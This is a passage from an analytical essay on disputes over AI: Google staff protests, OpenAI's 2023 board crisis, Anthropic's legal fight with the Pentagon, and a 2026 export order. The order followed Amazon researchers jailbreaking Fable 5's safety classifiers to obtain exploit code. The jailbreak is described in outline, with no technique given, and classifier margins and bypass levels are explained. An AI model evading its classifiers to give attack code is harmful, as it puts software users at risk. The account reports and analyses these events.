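Management seems to have learned from Maven as well. A former employee who resigned over the project said that Google later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government (The National, *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

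In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promises on weapons and surveillance that employees had won in 2018. It replaced them with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as Fortune (2025) reported. Google had made the promises voluntarily, so it could withdraw them without asking the employees, and no law or contract gave them a way to object.

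By December 2025, all Pentagon personnel could use Google's Gemini chatbot on a military platform, and a few months later Google was negotiating over classified work. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google would not know about harmful uses on a secret network and could not stop them. More than 20 of the signatories were directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026).

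*'Incredibly Ashamed'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Google signed the contract within hours. The Pentagon may now use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and Google has no veto. The two sides agreed that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts cited by Nolan doubt that anyone could enforce this, and Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Such deals are worth up to $200 million each, which is so little for a company of Google's size that the immediate revenue can hardly explain why it ignored the letter.

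About 1,000 employees eventually signed, a quarter as many as in 2018. Others tried to persuade senior colleagues in private, including Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, who spent two months trying. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also drafted a set of limits for government contracts, which he says nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon.

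Turner left, and so did a Google director, who said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October 2026 two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military work. Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday in what Biddle calls a personal "sick-out" (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, so her absence probably did not affect the Pentagon. She has since concluded that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*).

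Some Google DeepMind employees in London want to unionise and have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini. In spring 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed a request for recognition. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's employees as a whole had not voted. On 20 May it declined voluntary recognition but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

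By 1 December a ballot of about 1,200 employees was approaching. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the organisers, reports management's view that a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If that view prevails, the employees could win the ballot and still have no say over military contracts.

So far Google has made a smaller concession, over a clause that barred DeepMind's British employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Within two weeks of Liguori and Kirsch drawing attention to the clause, Google told staff that it would not enforce it against people who left and had dropped the lifelong part for new employees, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google gave up little, because British law already voids any term that stops workers from making legally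 protected disclosures.

Google had more reason to resist its employees in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI had all accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. Anthropic, the one company that refused, had lost its military business, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Google could present the contract as normal and a refusal as dangerous. The employees also had less leverage. Technology companies had been cutting staff, and some people at Google had never heard of the letter, because management said so little about the deal. A researcher who resigned in protest could easily find another job, but most of the obvious employers had signed much the same contract.

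### Five days at OpenAI

The staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the threat to quit far more effectively in November 2023, in a dispute over who should run it. On Friday 17 November, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, became interim chief executive.

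Altman's supporters negotiated with the board over the weekend about his return, but the talks failed, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Late Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then hired Altman to lead a new AI research group, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

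On Monday about 500 employees threatened in a published letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The number of signatures passed 700 that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed by the end of the day, but three directors were still holding out. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he was a director and had helped to remove Altman three days earlier.

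OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

OpenAI's board had as much legal authority over Altman as the Atomic Energy Commission had over Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. But the commission could consult other physicists, whereas the board would have had only the model weights and 23 employees if everyone who threatened to leave had done so.

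It is less clear whose victory this was. The employees and Altman wanted the same thing, and investors were also pressing for his return. Microsoft had signalled that it would not oppose his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. A reporter for Fortune (2023) understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. Many employees also had money at stake in a share sale that was due to close in early December and might fall through if the company collapsed.

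Still, investors had pressed the board all weekend without success, and the board gave in only after nearly all the employees had signed the letter. The letter therefore probably made a large difference in Dahl's sense, by making Altman's return much more likely than it had been on Sunday night. Microsoft's offer also made a difference, and its effect can't be separated from the letter's. Employees would have risked both their jobs and their shares without the offer, and Microsoft would have gained a famous executive but few of the people who knew how to train OpenAI's models if the employees had not been willing to join him.

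None of this shows whether the staff could have forced Altman to do something he opposed. A better test came in early 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but he did not cancel it. Legal experts think the published terms restrict surveillance more than Google's do. The protest may have contributed to that, but nobody can say how much was due to the staff rather than the customers.

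### Do researchers have more power than chief executives?

The Brookings commentary suggests that the staff of AI companies "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history" and have more influence over the technology than their chief executives. It cites the revolt at OpenAI as evidence, which is odd because the employees used their power to restore a chief executive.

The author's better argument is that researchers, through their ordinary work, influence what a company builds, how it tests a new model and whom it hires. They often see a flaw before their managers do, and they may affect a model in hundreds of small ways without having to win an open dispute. But this influence has limits, several of which the author admits. Perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a dangerous model. Executives control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more for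 training one model, and when someone resigns in protest, somebody else takes the job.

Employees also disagree with each other, as the atomic scientists did in 1945. Almost everyone at OpenAI wanted Altman back, but AI researchers disagree about military work. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about contracts with war departments. The two causes can attract similar numbers of signatures. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in March 2026, and more than 1,200 from four companies called for slower development that July, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes the employees' bargaining power to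 the same scarcity as the Brookings author, but finds signs that they have resisted military work less in recent years.

Employees who own shares have another reason to be careful, because they lose money if a strike damages the company. High pay and stock options help explain why unions are rare in the industry. In the United States, only 3.7 per cent of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

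Scarcity protects some employees much more than others. The few who can extend the frontier are very hard to replace, and Steinhorn says DeepMind is so worried about losing researchers that it has not laid anyone off for years. But most of the people who sign an open letter at a company like Google do other work. If 1,000 of them sign and none of the leading researchers would leave, management can wait. At OpenAI, the leading researchers signed along with everyone else, and they could have started work elsewhere the next morning.

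Even the leading researchers may become easier to replace as AI does more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work. People still supervised the work Claude led, and OpenAI's staff still set the company's research priorities.

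If the trend continues, a research strike would do less damage each year, because the company could continue much of the work without the strikers. The few people who direct the automated research might gain leverage for a while, since more would depend on each of them. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that employees should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI is able to replace researchers too.

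## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, 2026

In 2018 Google's employees had to push a reluctant management into giving up a military contract, but at Anthropic, in the winter of 2025–26, the chief executive himself, Dario Amodei, turned down the military's terms. He was willing to supply the company's AI model, Claude, for most military uses, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, would not let a supplier set such limits.

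Anthropic and the department had worked together closely. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review. The rest of this history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which drew mostly on undisputed facts. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Officials could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had not identified the company as a supply chain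 risk until March 2026.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department now insisted on the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

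### The case for each side

Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very grave. Any manufacturer might give such a warning about a product, and it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an official may be free to read one citizen's public posts, but the legislators who allowed this were not thinking of a machine that could read everyone's. "All lawful uses" might then include something that no legislature had considered. Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

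The department's best argument is that the president and Congress, unlike Amodei, answer to voters. If the law on surveillance has gaps, Congress can fill them. The department also had a practical worry about exceptions to the two limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another contractor. An officer would prefer a supplier that had never raised the question, even though Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use and Michael did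 not identify anything the company did to stop it.

Claude's use in other companies' products added to the worry. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November television interview in which Michael pointed out that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers. He said Anthropic was a risk to the supply chain if its terms kept those suppliers from using Claude to develop weapons. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the department's case more moderately. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

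The argument from democracy seems much stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit, because Anthropic knows more than the department about how reliable Claude is but has no special authority on what surveillance the law should allow. Still, a company that declines to sell something has not made a decision for the country, and the department could buy elsewhere. Lin and the government agreed that the department was free to do so, but disagreed over what else it could do to Anthropic.

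### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

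On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. But agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

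The department completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to bar contractors from using them in their work for the department.

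### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, in Lin's court in San Francisco. It challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued. Lin (2026) emphasised that the department did not have to use Claude and could change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains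 vital AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran. The two orders allowed civilian agencies to return to Claude, while the department could continue removing it from its own systems and its contractors' military work.

The final rulings, in August and September, followed the same pattern. The legal definitions account for much of the difference.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
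|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | yes | no |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | yes | no |
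| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | yes | no, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | designation unlawful | designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin ruled on 27 August. Congress had passed the older law in 2010 because it feared suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. She concluded that it covers secret sabotage and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work.

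Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's executives testified that this was impossible because a model on the department's systems does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. They said the company can only offer a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence against this testimony and stopped relying on Michael's claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

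On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks can count as manipulating the design and operation of a product under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he had "no reason to doubt" that the company had "noble intentions", but the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He concluded that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and within its contract.

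The majority was untroubled by the evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the department has it. Katsas had explained his thinking at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said everyone knew the department would need a new model in three months, and that model would be "totally different from the AI of today". Lin's answer to this worry was that the department decides when to install a new model. But if the department distrusted each new version, it would have to fight using old software or accept a new version that might refuse an order. The majority also allowed the department to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing its uses of Claude system by system.

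Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She relied on a traditional rule for reading lists, under which a general phrase at the end takes its meaning from the specific items before it. For example, a notice that bans "knives, guns and other objects" from an aircraft does not ban sandwiches. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which comes after sabotage and malicious functions, should likewise cover only intentional subversion or deception.

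Henderson's reading seems more natural for a definition that begins with sabotage. The majority can reply that Congress chose "any person" instead of "an adversary" in the newer 2018 law, presumably for a reason. But their interpretation has a serious problem, which is that it is too broad. The National Law Review notes that it could cover a software company that cuts off customers who do not pay or sends out routine updates. Large AI companies generally train their models to refuse some requests, so under it the law would apply to Anthropic's competitors too, and the Secretary of War would decide which of them to exclude.

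### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, so the courts did not contradict each other on the meaning of the two laws, but they did on the First Amendment.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win if it proved that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin found direct evidence in Michael's memorandum, which attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone in the department calling the company untrustworthy. The threat of a designation came only after newspapers had reported the dispute.

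The D.C. Circuit majority thought that the contract explained everything. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any punishment, and the department had kept negotiating even after he published essays on the subject. It acted when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Part of the disagreement comes from what each court had to judge. Lin was also considering Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, which are much harder to explain by a disagreement over military uses. (A civilian agency that used Claude to design a website was hardly endangering a military operation.)

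Lin also inferred, less convincingly, that the government could not sincerely have regarded Anthropic as a danger, because Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential. But buyers have the most reason to fear an unreliable supplier when its product is essential. That fear could justify finding a second supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic was a saboteur, as § 3252 requires. Michael's friendly email of 4 March is harder to reconcile with a sincere fear of Anthropic. If he believed that a hostile company might sabotage its software, a signed contract would not have protected him, and the government's lawyers later argued that the risk existed whatever the contract said.

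Amodei was less restrained in a memorandum to his staff than in his emails to Michael. On the day of the break, he reportedly wrote that the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department were "safety theater", and that much of what OpenAI and the department said about them was lies. The government cited the memorandum in court as a reason for distrust, but according to the record before Lin, it became public on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

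### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic also accused the panel of ignoring plain evidence of retaliation. The court's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

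The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The designation under § 4713 was still in force in late November. It covers the department and work that contractors do for it, and other agencies remain free to use Claude. MeriTalk reports that Lin's August ruling also struck down final orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury, to stop using Claude.

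### How replaceable Anthropic was

Hegseth was right that other companies would accept his terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break on 27 February, and Google and several other large technology companies accepted similar terms. The Pentagon had also found other suppliers when Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, but this time it had several developers of frontier models to choose from.

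Replacing Claude still took time. Michael admitted in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on its classified systems, where installing a model takes far more work than on a public cloud. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* quotes his promise that this would happen "never again". The military reportedly still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Although Trump and Hegseth both called Anthropic a danger to national security, they also both demanded that it continue its service for up to six more months.

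Anthropic had the most leverage over the department during those months, but it did not try to use it. Amodei offered a smooth handover instead. Threatening to withdraw Claude during a war would have put soldiers at risk, confirmed the government's accusation and perhaps led to the criminal penalties Trump had mentioned. By 20 November, Michael could say that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

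In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software and harder to replace than its older models, and began to offer it for defensive work. Within weeks of the designation, Amodei was discussing possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin's August order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest removed its older ones. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. The two decisions may be consistent, since an agency that uses a model to find flaws in its own software takes a smaller risk than an army that relies on one in battle. But they suggest that officials' distrust of Anthropic depended partly on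 how much they needed the product.

Amodei gained access to the White House because of Mythos, but his visit did not change policy. The Department of War kept the designation, and in June the Commerce Department issued an export order against two of Anthropic's newest models.

### What each side won and lost

The department refused the two limits and never had to accept them. It also won a ruling that, if it stands, lets it exclude almost any supplier whose product might refuse a task. But it gave up a model that its secretary admired, spent months replacing it during a war, and lost in court over the broadest of its measures. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, so nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed it. Compelling Anthropic might also have achieved little, because the department would have depended on unwilling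 experts to train the next model. The trade-off Johansen and Kruck describe between control over private experts and those experts' competence would have been especially sharp in that case.

Anthropic kept its limits on Claude but lost its contract and its other business with the department. Early in the litigation, it feared that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Lin suspended the widest measures within a month, so the ban assumed in the revenue estimate never took full effect. The government's lawyers later cited reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation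 had reportedly passed $900 billion, and on 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Anthropic could afford to lose its government contract because it had private customers, unlike the aerospace companies in Leung's study. Oppenheimer had no other customers for his advice when he lost his clearance in 1954. The two cases are otherwise alike, since the judges found Oppenheimer loyal and Anthropic well-meaning but ruled in both cases that the government could stop using their services.

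Amodei had also wanted to keep the government from using AI in the two ways he objected to, but he achieved much less on that front. The department can now turn to several other companies. OpenAI and Google did include terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons in their own agreements, and the publicity around Anthropic's refusal may have encouraged this. It is doubtful, however, that anyone can enforce Google's terms. In Dahl's terms, Anthropic had power over what Claude would do for the military but, as far as anyone can tell, little over the military's use of AI in general.

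The dispute may have affected other suppliers more than it affected Anthropic, because few of them could expect to grow during a similar blacklisting. Washington Technology reported that one person in the contracting industry told the news site Nextgov/FCW in April that companies now feared losing government work over their public positions, and "not because you've done a poor job".

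## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the Department of War blacklisted Anthropic, it was acting as a customer, and the company could still sell Claude to almost everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports, and within hours no customer anywhere could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software against attack.

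The order was a letter to one company. The Commerce Department can privately inform an exporter that a particular export needs a licence, even if no published rule requires one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to specific customers in China. The letter that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent to Dario Amodei on 12 June was much broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times (2026). Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer at its San Francisco office use a model she had worked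 on.

### Eighteen days in June

The export order contrasted with an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. The order specified that nothing in the section on the scheme authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it was probably not ready when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

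Accounts differ on whether Anthropic followed the spirit of the order. Officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release the model. Both accounts could be sincere, since so many agencies were involved.

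On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to withhold. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

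Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, so a wish to damage Anthropic seems an unlikely motive for its warning. GeekWire notes that the company had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

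One official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

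More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government that Sunday to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday, while Lutnick held regular calls with the company. On 26 June he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). More than 100 American institutions regained access, and Anthropic's foreign employees could use the model too. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

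### How dangerous was the bypass?

According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

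Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A jailbreak, which gets past a classifier, may therefore reach only material inside that margin. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one harmful ability, and a "universal" one unlocks a whole class of them. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic placed this finding in the mildest category.

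Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If these results are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all frontier model releases, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

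This is a good argument about the specific bypass, but Anthropic was testing a reported flaw in its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials could also reasonably worry about the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Even a small bypass matters more when the model is that capable, because someone may find a way to widen it. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

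But a worldwide ban was a strange way to address that worry, because the letter applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China.

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers think Mythos 5's hacking ability gives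 some factual support to concerns about those services, but they know of no precedent for using this power against every foreign person in every country.

Their larger doubt concerns the word "export", because customers use Claude over the internet without ever receiving the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought it had none. (The rule of November 2026 on renting chips in foreign data centres raised the same problem.)

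Just Security was also concerned that the department gave no public reasons and did not explain why it singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection with the military contract dispute. Just Security argued that the department could end such speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives asked similar questions in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their questions included whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law on emerging technologies requires.

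An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it after 18 days, which left a court little time to examine it. Lawsuits like this can take years. Daniel Bernstein spent years in court over his right to publish an encryption program. A company that suddenly loses its best product therefore has a strong reason to negotiate instead of suing, even if it would probably win.

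### Who decided what

| Decision | Who made it | Whose knowledge it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| To release Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic's, with outside testers |
| To treat the bypass as a security threat | Trump administration | Amazon's |
| To cut off American users too | Anthropic, to comply with the order | Anthropic's |
| To restore Mythos 5 to some institutions | Commerce Department | the government's and Anthropic's |
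| How to block the bypass | Anthropic | Anthropic's, using Amazon's report |
| To lift the controls | Commerce Department | Anthropic's, checked by government testers |

By Dahl's measure, the Commerce Department's power over the release was close to total. According to the official, the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic refused. A few hours later the department ordered the company to stop serving foreigners, and it complied. Amodei's staff knew far more about the model than Lutnick's did, but that knowledge gave them no way to keep it online.

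The government still depended on the companies' knowledge to end the crisis. It had learned of the bypass from Amazon and needed Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the department had to stop the release. The department has not given its own detailed account.

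In the same announcement, Anthropic undertook to do four things:

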